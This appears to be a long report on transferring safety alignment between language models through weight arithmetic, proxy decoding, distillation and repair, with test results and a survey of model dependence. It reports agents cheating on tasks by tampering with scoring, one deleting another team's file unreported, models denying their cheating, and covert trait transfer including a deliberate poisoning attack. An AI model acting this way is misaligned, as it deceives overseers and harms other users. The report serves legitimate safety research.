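Each θ is the full list of a model's weights, and α sets how much of the difference to add. With three weights instead of 8 billion and α = 1, the calculation looks like this:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ_base | 0.50 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| θ_aligned | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.70 |
| Difference | +0.10 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| θ_student | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| θ_new | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

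Alignment changed the first weight and language training changed the second, so the new model keeps both changes. The two kinds of training moved the third weight in opposite directions, so the sum is a compromise between them. The method works well when there are few such conflicts. Setting α to 0.5 would give 0.55, 0.40 and 0.95, which would disturb the language training less but also add less alignment.

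*Chat Vector* (2023) proposed this method for adding instruction following and harmlessness to models trained further in a new language. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) used it because no open-weight model was fluent enough in Cantonese to serve as a teacher, a problem the health team may well share. The merged 8-billion-parameter model scored 3.2% higher than the Qwen model that supplied the difference. The 30-billion-parameter version scored 2.6% lower than the model that supplied its difference, mostly because it did worse on MMLU in English.

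The difference in weights between an aligned model and its base can only transfer what developers taught the aligned model. In *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) added the difference between Llama 3's aligned and base versions to the newer Llama 3.1 base model. At 70 billion parameters, the result reached about 95% of the official Llama 3.1 assistant's average performance without any further training. The 8-billion-parameter version matched the official assistant at following instructions (72.3 against 71.5) but was far behind in competition mathematics (28.9 against 49.7), presumably because Meta had improved its mathematics training between the two releases. These tests measured capability, so they don't show how much caution transferred.

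The subtraction makes sense only if the same position in each list of weights does the same job. The models must have the same architecture and tokenizer, and they must descend from the same pretrained weights or, as with Llama 3 and 3.1, closely related ones. Models with the same design but separate pretraining store their abilities in different places. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) notes that weight differences limit a developer to one base model. The borrower also needs the exact base version the aligned model was built from, which owners don't always release.

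### Safety gained and ability lost

*Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) reports the most encouraging result for the health team. It applied the formula with α = 1 to medical and financial versions of Llama 3 8B. On a set of adversarial prompts, the medical model's safe responses rose from 29.7% to 98.3%, while its average score on five medical tests fell only from 61.4 to 61.3. The financial model's safe responses rose from 53.0% to 97.9%, and its score on financial tests fell by 0.4 points. The merge took three or four minutes on one GPU. But the same method made a Qwen mathematics model less safe and worse at mathematics.

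More recent tests confirm that the tradeoff depends heavily on the model. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, fine-tuned two aligned assistants to sort questions from Yahoo Answers by topic, which eliminated most of their refusals. They then compared two repairs. One added the whole difference in weights between a safe and an unsafe version of the model. The other, LSSF, added only the part of that difference along the directions most active when the safe model refuses a harmful request.

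| Model | Repair | Sorting accuracy | Harmful requests refused, three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 68% | 20%, 52%, 12% |
| | Whole difference | 63% | 94%, 92%, 81% |
| | LSSF | 68% | 100%, 99%, 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 63% | 4%, 49%, 12% |
| | Whole difference | 25% | 33%, 86%, 62% |
| | LSSF | 64% | 100%, 99%, 99% |

Adding the whole difference lowered Qwen's accuracy by five points, which a developer might accept, but it made Llama nearly useless at its task. LSSF avoided the loss in both cases. However, sorting questions is a narrow skill, and a refusal rate near 100% doesn't show whether the model would also refuse a reasonable question about overdoses.

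Models that reason at length seem especially easy to damage. In *ReasonAny*, Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026) merged a safety-tuned Qwen2.5 7B with a reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Adding the two models' weight differences lowered the reasoning model's average over nine ability tests from 64.9 to 44.6, and only lowered its score on HarmBench, where lower is safer, from 0.46 to 0.40. Their own method selects the weights that matter most for safety and those that carry the reasoning, and leaves out any that are in both sets. The resulting model averaged 59.3 on the ability tests and scored 0.08 on HarmBench, as safe as the safety-tuned model. Its score on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, still fell from 60.0 to 33.3.

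A developer can also borrow much less than a full set of differences. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took a single direction from an aligned parent model and strengthened it in a medical version of Llama 2. They used the direction that best distinguishes the parent's internal response to harmful prompts from its response to harmless ones. An early form of the method cut the success rate of an automated jailbreak from 31% to 4%. Using the medical model's own version of that direction only cut it to 25%, so the original aligned model was still useful after the fine-tuning.

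### Combining models while they run

A developer can leave all the weights alone and combine the models' predictions for each token. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, did this with a large base model and two small models, one aligned and one not:

```
log p_new(v) = log p_large(v) + [ log p_small-aligned(v) − log p_small-base(v) ] + c
```

Here v is a possible next token, and c is a constant that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies the large model's probability for each token by the factor by which alignment changed that token's probability in the small model. Suppose the large model gives "aspirin" and "paracetamol" equal probability in a reply about a child's fever. If alignment made "aspirin" one-tenth as likely in the small model and "paracetamol" twice as likely, "paracetamol" will be 20 times as likely as "aspirin" in the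 combined system.

Liu and colleagues used a pair of 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models to steer the 70-billion-parameter base model. On average, this closed 88% of the gap between the large base model and Meta's own aligned version. Toxic completions fell from 67.4% to zero. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 9.6% to 32.0%, compared with 51.8% for Meta's aligned version. Caution seems to transfer from a small model more easily than skill does, which helps developers who mainly want to reuse a model's alignment.

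The method requires all three models to have the same vocabulary, and the developer needs access to the large model's score for every token. The developer also has to run all three for every answer. The requirements on the weights are looser than for merging, since only the two small models need a common origin.

Some methods avoid the vocabulary requirement. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) converts predictions about tokens into predictions about bytes, the units in which computers store text. It used a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models to steer Llama 3.1 8B. *ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) translates each suggested token into text and then into the other model's tokens. It mixes in the aligned model's predictions only at the beginning of an answer, where refusals usually start, and doesn't need a matching base model.

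AlignBeam, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant as the aligned model, raised a medical Llama's refusals on HarmBench's standard requests from 16.8% to 78.4%. On WildJailbreak's more elaborate attacks, refusals rose only from 14.1% to 16.2%. AlignBeam also made a general Llama model refuse 22.3% of a set of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts, up from 11.0%. The medical model lost just 0.4 points on a medical exam, but it had scored only 13.1% to begin with. Answers took about two to five times as much computation, and the team would need that extra computation for as long as it ran the service.

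### Repairing a copy with its original as teacher

If fine-tuning has already damaged a model, its developer can use the original aligned version as a teacher. Thinking Machines tried this with on-policy distillation after training Qwen3-8B on internal company documents. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains that the checkpoint from before the fine-tuning served as the teacher and restored behaviour that the new training had erased. According to Yiran's notes on the experiment, the model's instruction-following score was 85% originally, 79% after training on the documents and 83% after the repair. During the repair, its score on questions about the documents rose from 36% to 41%.

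*On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to restore refusals after a developer fine-tunes an aligned model on data from an untrustworthy supplier. The data teaches a useful skill but also contains harmful answers, which weaken the model's refusals. The method, ROPD, uses two frozen teachers. The original aligned model is the safety teacher, and the damaged model is the task teacher because it has the new skill. The student starts as a copy of the damaged model. ROPD picks a teacher for each training example based on the example's source, using the safety teacher for harmful prompts and the task teacher for ordinary task examples.

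At each position in the text, the student minimises this loss:

```
loss_t = Σ_(v in top K) q(v) · log( q(v) / p(v) )  +  q_rest · log( q_rest / p_rest )
```

- q(v) is the chosen teacher's probability for token v, and p(v) is the student's.
- The sum covers the K tokens that the teacher considers most likely. K was 50 in the tests of each teacher's role.
- q_rest and p_rest are the total probabilities that the teacher and the student give to all other tokens.

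If the safety teacher gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.1, that word adds about 2 to the loss. On task examples the student begins with the same probabilities as its teacher, so the loss starts at zero and rises only if the safety training disturbs the skill. The published algorithm goes through stored examples and uses the teachers' probabilities to correct the student. Despite the paper's title, it has no step in which the student generates its own text.

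Guo, Ma and colleagues tested three aligned models on three skills: writing SQL database queries, summarising dialogues and writing shell commands. After the SQL training, the models answered between 60% and 65% of 700 harmful test prompts, as judged by a larger Qwen model. Between 60% and 71% of their SQL queries exactly matched the correct one.

The researchers also varied the prompt template, the fixed text and markers that software puts around a user's message. The table covers supplier data that used each model's native chat template. The developer then repaired and tested the model with either that template or a bare one. Each cell gives the share of harmful prompts answered, with the SQL score in brackets.

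| Model | Template for repair and test | Original model | Adding a safety difference | ROPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Native | 1.7% | 6.3% (0.600) | 2.4% (0.626) |
| | Bare | 18.6% | 53.1% (0.036) | 28.3% (0.566) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Native | 9.3% | 14.9% (0.694) | 7.9% (0.696) |
| | Bare | 29.6% | 66.4% (0.060) | 22.6% (0.562) |
| Gemma 2 9B | Native | 2.4% | 5.6% (0.686) | 5.3% (0.689) |
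| | Bare | 6.7% | 45.7% (0.079) | 11.6% (0.586) |

With the native template, weight arithmetic did nearly as well as ROPD. With the bare template, weight arithmetic destroyed the skill and left the model unsafe, while ROPD kept most of the skill and brought the model's safety fairly close to the original's. ROPD couldn't be expected to do much better than the original, which was its teacher. When the researchers repaired Llama 2 with the native template and then switched to the bare one, harmful answers rose from 2.4% to 19.7%. They present this as a limit of all current repairs, and the four other methods they tested did worse, at 22.3% to 42.3%. But the undamaged Llama 2 had a harmful answer rate of 18.6% under the same conditions, so most of the weakness was there before fine-tuning.

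Most of the safety improvement came from the safety teacher. In a test with the bare template, removing the task teacher raised the share of harmful answers from 20.1% to 23.0% and lowered the SQL score from 0.607 to 0.563. Replacing the damaged task teacher with one trained only on clean SQL data raised the SQL score to 0.692, but required another training run.

A repair with 1,250 task examples and 250 harmful prompts took about 15 minutes and reduced Llama's harmful answers from 62.1% to 2.4%. The rate was 9.3% with roughly twice as many examples and 1.8% with four times as many, so differences of a few points between methods may be noise. The tests didn't measure excessive refusals. The health team's problem would be milder because its clinic conversations contain no deliberately harmful answers. The team also already has both teachers, since it has the assistant it downloaded and its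 own fine-tuned copy.

### Staying within one model family

| Method | What the borrower needs | Which models it can involve |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an aligned model | The aligned weights | That model and its descendants |
| Adding a difference | The aligned model, its matching base, and a student with the same architecture and tokenizer | Descendants of one base model, or of very close relatives |
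| Combining predictions | A small aligned model, its matching base, and a large model that reveals all its token scores | Models with the same vocabulary, unless the developer translates between vocabularies |
| Repairing with the original | The original aligned model and the fine-tuned copy | One model and its own descendant |

If the health team builds on Apertus, it can borrow weights only from other Apertus models, unless it uses the slower run-time methods that translate between vocabularies. It couldn't use a safer Qwen assistant for weight arithmetic. The same may be true of the next Apertus if its developers change the architecture or start pretraining again. Answers and preference pairs are ordinary text, so the team could reuse them with any model. A team that relies on weights would benefit from keeping some of that text, along with its own copies of the base and aligned versions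 it started from.

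## What survives the copying and which faults come with it

A developer who downloads an aligned model's weights gets its trained caution along with everything else, but one who trains a new model on its answers, a method called distillation, may not. The companies that own the most widely copied models argue that distillation transfers the abilities without the safeguards, and much of the dispute about the method depends on whether they are right.

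### What the laboratories claim

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude on a large scale. It wrote in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that models built this way "are unlikely to retain those safeguards", meaning its protections against uses such as bioweapons development and cyberattacks. It published no test of a copied model to support this. By October its wording was narrower. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), it wrote that distillation lets companies build models close to the frontier which "in practice" have come out without matching safeguards. This claim is about the models those companies released, and it could be true even if safe behaviour were easy to copy, because a company may not bother to copy it.

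OpenAI's November statement, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, opens with a section on why distillation is a safety issue. According to webindia123's summary, *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026), OpenAI argues that unauthorised distillation can let another model reproduce advanced capabilities without inheriting the original's protections. The only training experiment in the summary concerns capability. Models trained on another model's exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than models trained on summaries of that reasoning. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which OpenAI belongs, words the safety claim more cautiously, saying that copiers can replicate capabilities "without necessarily replicating" the safety measures.

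A closed service has safeguards outside the model, including classifiers that screen prompts and answers, and staff who investigate suspicious accounts. Customers receive only text, so a student model can't learn these protections from it, and a developer that copies the model has to build its own. Trained behaviour, such as refusing to help with a poisoning, may carry over, depending on what the developer copies. The health team might copy only a skill, such as summarising clinic notes, or set out to copy the reference model's caution, or collect answers to every kind of prompt and copy whatever is in them.

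### Copying only a skill

A student can learn refusals directly only from examples that contain them. The campaigns Anthropic described concentrated on coding, tool use and reasoning, and ordinary programming prompts rarely call for a refusal. Nothing obvious in such data would make a base model cautious. But many small developers start with a model that someone has already aligned, and they need to know whether it stays cautious after training on this data.

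*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three pairs of aligned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The teachers had 7 to 9 billion parameters and the students 2 to 3 billion. All the training data came from Dolly, a collection of 15,000 harmless instructions with answers written by people. Half of the loss trained the student to predict the written answer, and the other half trained it to match the teacher's token probabilities. The researchers trained some students with the model's native chat template and others on bare text, then tested all of them with the native template on four sets of harmful requests.

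The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded on the two broader sets. The students in the third column serve as a control because they trained only on the written answers, without a teacher.

| Student and test | Before | No teacher, native template | Teacher, bare template | Teacher, native template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
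| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

Distillation with the native template made every student less safe. But for Qwen on both tests, and for Gemma on SORRY-Bench, training without a teacher did slightly more damage. In those cases, most of the harm seems to come from further training on harmless data, which weakens refusals with or without distillation. Llama on HarmBench is the clearest case of the teacher making things worse. On the two simpler sets, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, the distilled students still refused nearly all blunt requests, and no attack success rate rose above 11%.

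Training on bare text did much less damage, except to Llama on HarmBench, but the students also learned less from it. Llama's score for overlap with reference answers was 19.8 before training, 24.8 after training on bare text and 29.0 after training with the native template. A student that has only seen bare text probably reverts to its earlier behavior, good and bad, when the usual chat markers appear.

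Budathoki and colleagues also gave teacher and student different templates, and concluded that the student's template matters most. Their results fit at least as well with the possibility that mismatched templates weaken the teacher's signal, since large damage appeared only when the templates matched. With Gemma, 18.3% of SORRY-Bench requests succeeded when only the student used the native template, 16.9% when only the teacher did, and 51.4% when both did. Llama's HarmBench rate was between 11% and 14% whenever the templates differed, and 30% or 40% when they matched. These results don't give a developer enough reason to treat either template as a reliable safeguard.

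A larger survey found a different kind of damage. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, ran 46 tests on 121 models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. One group of tests uses simple language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, with the wording altered to mislead the model. The Llama model's score on these tests fell from 56.9 to 2.6 after R1 distillation, and the Qwen model's also dropped sharply. Models that another developer, Deep Cogito, had distilled from the same two families did much better, and the Qwen one improved.

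Deniz and colleagues blame the training method. R1's students learned from finished answers and never got feedback on their own text, which the researchers say made them overconfident and sensitive to small changes in wording. To support this, they compared the models' internal states on 50 of the altered prompts. The R1-distilled models' states had an average similarity to the originals' of below 0.1, on a scale where 1 is identical, while Deep Cogito's scored 0.83 and 0.53.

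These tests contain no harmful requests, so the drop from 56.9 to 2.6 doesn't show a collapse in safety. The tasks offer two or three possible answers, so a model that guessed would usually score between 33 and 50. A score of 2.6 suggests that the distilled Llama often failed to give an answer in the expected form, perhaps because it was still reasoning when it reached a length limit. The two developers' models differ in their training data as well as their method, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. It does show that a copied model can have new weaknesses that people wouldn't expect from its teacher's reputation.

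### Copying caution on purpose

Students learn from safety examples when developers include them. The EASE students, which trained on a teacher's reasoning about safety policies, became much harder to jailbreak. This result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that copies lose safeguards.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) examined the same approach, which OpenAI calls deliberative alignment, with seven teachers and six students. Most of the teachers were models DeepSeek distilled from R1. The students ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the researchers tested them on three collections of jailbreaks and harmful requests.

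Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers, but they did not reliably produce safer students. Some strong teachers did poorly with particular students, even when both came from the same base model. This contradicts Shi and colleagues' finding, from a much smaller test, that smaller reasoning teachers work better for small students. Small teachers can also make a student less capable, which the earlier comparison did not show. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen student lost 48% to 57% of its score on general knowledge and school mathematics after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

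The students also remained inconsistent. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request and found many cases in which a student gave at least one unsafe answer but answered safely more than half the time. When a student answered unsafely, its token probabilities and internal states tended to be closer to those of the model before safety training than when it answered safely. So the students seem to retain their old behavior alongside the new, with chance partly determining which one shapes a given answer.

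One defence is to have the student write eight answers and keep the one whose internal state least resembles the original model's. On average, this cut successful attacks by 28% to 35%, depending on the test, and it still helped when reinforcement learning had been applied beforehand. It also lowered scores by about 8% on school mathematics and 11% on general knowledge, and the student has to write eight answers to every question. A health team with a small budget would probably use it only on messages that a guard model had already flagged.

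As with EASE, the same Llama Guard model filtered the training data and judged the final tests, and here it also supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

The student's size matters too. In Deniz and colleagues' survey, the average score across all nine test areas rose from 59.0 for a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters to 73.4 for one with 4 billion. A model with 27 billion reached only 76.3. They found a similar plateau at around 4 billion parameters in the Llama and Gemma families. An assistant with 8 billion parameters is well above that size, but a version meant to run on a cheap phone might not be.

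### Copying everything

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early study of broad copying, reached almost the opposite of the laboratories' conclusion. The researchers trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mainly from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge and programming, the copies barely improved on the base models, and adding more conversations hardly helped. The copies had learned to sound like ChatGPT without gaining most of its competence. They had also picked up some of its caution, and wrote less toxic text than the base models did.

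The part of that result about competence is out of date. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning generated by its R1 model. The student scored 55.5% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. Long reasoning shows a student how to reach an answer, which short chat replies mostly don't, and both the datasets and the base models are far better than in 2023. Facts are still harder to copy than methods. A student trained on R1's reasoning about medicine won't learn drug names that appear in neither its pretraining data nor the examples.

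The half about caution has held up better, though the 2023 study measured toxic language and did not try elaborate jailbreaks. A developer who copies a broad sample of a teacher's answers gets refusals in roughly the same proportion as the teacher produces them. Olmo 3 Think had safety examples to learn from because Ai2 included them in its training data. A developer who collects only mathematics and code, or who discards refusals because they look like failed answers, gets fewer refusals or none. The safety of a copy therefore depends largely on which prompts and filters its developer chooses.

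Broad copying also passes on the teacher's faults. A careful reader can spot and remove some of them from the data, such as a wrong dose or a flattering reply to a mistaken user, but others are not visible there.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) described the most surprising example in *Subliminal Learning*. They found that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data that has no apparent connection with it. Their simplest experiment went as follows:

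1. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls. This version was the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of random numbers.
3. A simple program discarded every reply that was not a plain list of numbers in the required format. They kept 10,000 replies.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, which had never seen the instruction about owls, on those lists.
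5. They asked this student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

The student named owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Number lists from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

The same thing happened with a more serious trait. The researchers made GPT-4.1 broadly malicious by training it on insecure code. They then had it write number lists, from which they also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful or hostile answers to about 10% of open-ended questions, compared with below 1% for students in the control groups. Inspecting such data offers little protection, since models asked to look for the hidden traits could not find them reliably.

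The effect was strong when teacher and student started from the same weights and mostly absent otherwise. GPT-4.1 nano's numbers did little to a Qwen student. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose teacher and student both start from weights θ₀, and the teacher has since moved by a small amount Δ, which includes its love of owls. For any input, let J be the matrix that describes how each of the model's outputs changes with each weight. Then:

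```
teacher's outputs − student's outputs  ≈  J Δ
student's training step                ≈  η Jᵀ (J Δ)
overlap of that step with Δ            ≈  η ‖J Δ‖²  ≥  0
```

The middle line is one training step, of size η, to reduce the squared difference between the outputs. The last line multiplies that step by Δ, weight by weight, and adds up the results. The total is a squared length, so it can't be negative. One small step towards the teacher's outputs therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's weights, and usually moves it closer, whether the input is numbers or sentences about owls. If the two models started from different weights, the student would have a different J, and the total could be positive or negative. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version of this. Their theorem covers a single small step, whereas real fine-tuning takes many steps and usually uses sampled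 text instead of full probabilities, so the theorem only partly explains their results.

Later work found that the effect is real but often fragile. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced it to a small number of tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Leaving those tokens out of the loss mostly stopped the transfer, and small changes such as rewording the prompts usually did too. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method into a deliberate attack that hides a trait in ordinary-looking text. The attack worked between unrelated models and still worked after another model paraphrased every example. An accidental quirk is therefore fairly easy to disrupt, but a supplier may be able to plant a trait deliberately.

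The health team runs little of this accidental risk when it trains Apertus on a closed assistant's answers, because the two models don't share an origin. The risk is greater when teacher and student do, as when a developer merges its own specialist models or uses the original model to repair a damaged copy. Preference pairs also call for some caution, because Blank and colleagues passed on a tendency to agree with mistaken users through neutral data.

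### Whether a teacher deserves the role

A student may acquire faults that nobody can see in the data, so the team would like to know that its teacher has few of them. Until recently, it had to rely mainly on what the teacher's developer published. Gray Swan's tracker, which appeared in December 2026, is an attempt to measure such faults independently. Its test of cheating has drawn the most attention.

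The test gives an AI agent 25 ordinary work tasks that it could appear to complete by cheating. The tasks span 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary the agent should respect, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

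OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A high rate may be a sign of wider problems. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

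The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be noise, but small differences mean much less. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. A single scenario could account for the gap between the best OpenAI and Anthropic models.

Even a perfect score on cheating would cover only one fault. Gray Swan measures others separately, and the scores don't rise and fall together: Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 18.6% for cheating, 17.0% for flattery and 30.7% for manipulative design. Cheating rates can also differ greatly between tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks earlier in 2026. Most of them would not admit it when asked. Those were earlier models and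 harder tasks, so the finding is compatible with a low cheating rate on office work, but that low rate is weak evidence of honesty in general.

The score also leaves out nearly everything the health team needs to know, such as whether a model recognises an emergency in a regional language. It describes only teachers, and the evidence on deliberative alignment shows that a safer teacher doesn't always make a safer student. An agent's habit of cheating would probably matter most to a developer that copies records of agents at work. It is harder to see how that habit would get into answers about cough syrup, at least when the teacher and student are unrelated models.

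Deniz and colleagues' broader survey makes the choice of teacher look even harder. R1, which wrote Olmo 3 Think's safety examples, scored 97.4 for handling plainly harmful requests but only 51.8 for resisting jailbreaks. Qwen3.5 27B scored 99.5 on jailbreaks and 48.4 on privacy. When the researchers weighted the nine areas for different uses, such as health care or programming, the leading model changed in four of six cases, and GPT-4o moved by up to 13 places in the ranking. The team could reasonably use one teacher for jailbreaks and another for questions about patient records.

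### Testing the copy

Whatever teacher the team chooses, it has to test the finished student, running in the same software and with the same chat template that patients will use. The studies above suggest what to include:

- Put the same questions to the student before and after training. A refusal rate of 80% is hard to interpret alone, but a fall from 95% to 80% means that the training did damage.
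- Ask each dangerous question several times. If the student gives an unsafe answer one time in five, a single try will miss the problem 80% of the time. Eight tries will miss it 17% of the time.
- Try several styles of jailbreak. In the aiXamine survey, the average gap between a model's best and worst category of jailbreak was 47 points, so success against one kind says little about the next.
- Include harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how much paracetamol is too much. Models that resisted jailbreaks better in the survey also tended to refuse more of these.
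- Have a clinician check facts and doses in the regional language, particularly in fluent, confident answers, because style copies more easily than knowledge.
- If any training data came from real clinics, try to make the student repeat names and details. Privacy scores had almost no relation to most other scores, so good behaviour elsewhere is no reassurance.
- Ask open-ended questions that have nothing to do with medicine, and look for opinions or hostility that nobody meant to teach. Training a second student on another teacher's answers to the same prompts would give the team something to compare with.

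The judge should be a different model from the one that filtered the training data. A test with too few questions can also miss rare failures. If the student passes every one of 300 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an assistant that answers 10,000 similar questions a month would fail on 100 of them.

Developers can get some of this free from aiXamine, a public platform where they can submit their own models. Its tests are existing research datasets, so the team would still have to write the questions about local remedies, local hospitals and how parents in the region describe a fever.

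## How few sources small developers depend on

Whichever teacher model a small team picks, many other developers are probably using it too. A few companies supply most of the answers, judgements and weights that others reuse, and some of those companies have learned from each other.

### Who learns from whom

Student models are best documented when their developers publish the training data. Nvidia does this for Nemotron, its family of open models, and Interconnects describes the latest ones as largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models. Ai2's Olmo models learned from both open and closed models.

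The record for xAI consists mostly of the word "partly", which Elon Musk said while testifying on 30 April 2026. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) reported it as an admission that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. According to the business site TechRound, which cites Reuters, Musk added that using other AIs "to validate your AI" was standard practice. Validation might mean only comparing a model's answers with a rival's, a much weaker form of borrowing than training on them. "Partly" also leaves open which models xAI used and for how much of its training.

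| Student | What it borrowed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron (Nvidia) | Answers, largely from Chinese open-weight models | Open training data, as Interconnects describes it |
| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | Answers and judgements from Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT models | Ai2's paper and open training data |
| Apertus (Swiss public project) | Judgements from several open-weight models | A talk by the project's co-lead |
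| R1-Distill models (DeepSeek) | Weights from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, answers from DeepSeek's own R1 | The models' names |
| Grok (xAI) | Something from OpenAI's models | Musk's testimony |

Most open models with more than 100 billion parameters that American organisations released between January and July 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The count includes copies that a company had only compressed or converted for its own chips, so it overstates how much new training took place. The American originals of that size included Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models, Inkling from Thinking Machines and Trinity-Large from Arcee AI.

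Beyond cases like these, it is mostly unknown which models developers used to train their own, because they keep their training recipes secret. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examined five years of Hugging Face downloads and found that, among the most popular models, those with publicly available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads up to 2022 but only about 40% in 2025. Even public training data may not record which model generated it. Any list of these dependencies is therefore biased towards developers who disclosed them voluntarily or had to testify under oath.

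### Which families developers build on

Reuse of a model's weights is easier to trace than reuse of its answers, because people who upload a model to Hugging Face can tag the model they built it from. Lambert and Brand (2026) used these tags in *The ATOM Report* to count new derivatives each month. They left out models with five or fewer downloads and files that only repackage a model for use on a personal computer.

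In February 2026, 69% of new derivative models were built on Qwen and 11% on Llama. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month, which may have inflated Qwen's share, but that share had been at least 40% since May 2025. Chinese models together accounted for 70%, so DeepSeek, Kimi and the other Chinese models made up only about 1%. DeepSeek has more influence among people who run very large models without modifying them.

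The default base model has changed before. Mistral's models were the base for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023, and Llama reached 44% in August 2024. By February 2026, the combined share of all European models had fallen to 4%.

Newer figures are running totals, so they react slowly to such changes. Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models in its August 2026 report, which Constellation Research quotes. Qwen's total was 2.6 times Meta's, which puts Meta at about 58,000. By the end of November Qwen had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's autumn report. Rai's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) reports that Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in August. The company presumably counts more kinds of derivatives, or derivatives on other sites.

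### The effective number of sources

A list of suppliers can look long even when one of them does nearly all the supplying. The effective number of sources corrects for this:

```
effective number = 1 / Σ s²
```

Here s is each source's fractional share, and the sum runs over all sources. Suppose a developer takes 50% of its training answers from one teacher, 30% from a second and 20% from a third. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38, and 1/0.38 is about 2.6. The developer's supply is therefore as concentrated as if it had 2.6 equal teachers. Three equal shares would give 3. A 90/10 split between two teachers gives only 1.2, so a second teacher with a small share adds little.

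The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard economic measure of concentration, is the sum of squared shares. Longpre and colleagues used it to measure the concentration of downloads on Hugging Face over time, and found that it fell sharply before starting to rise again in 2025.

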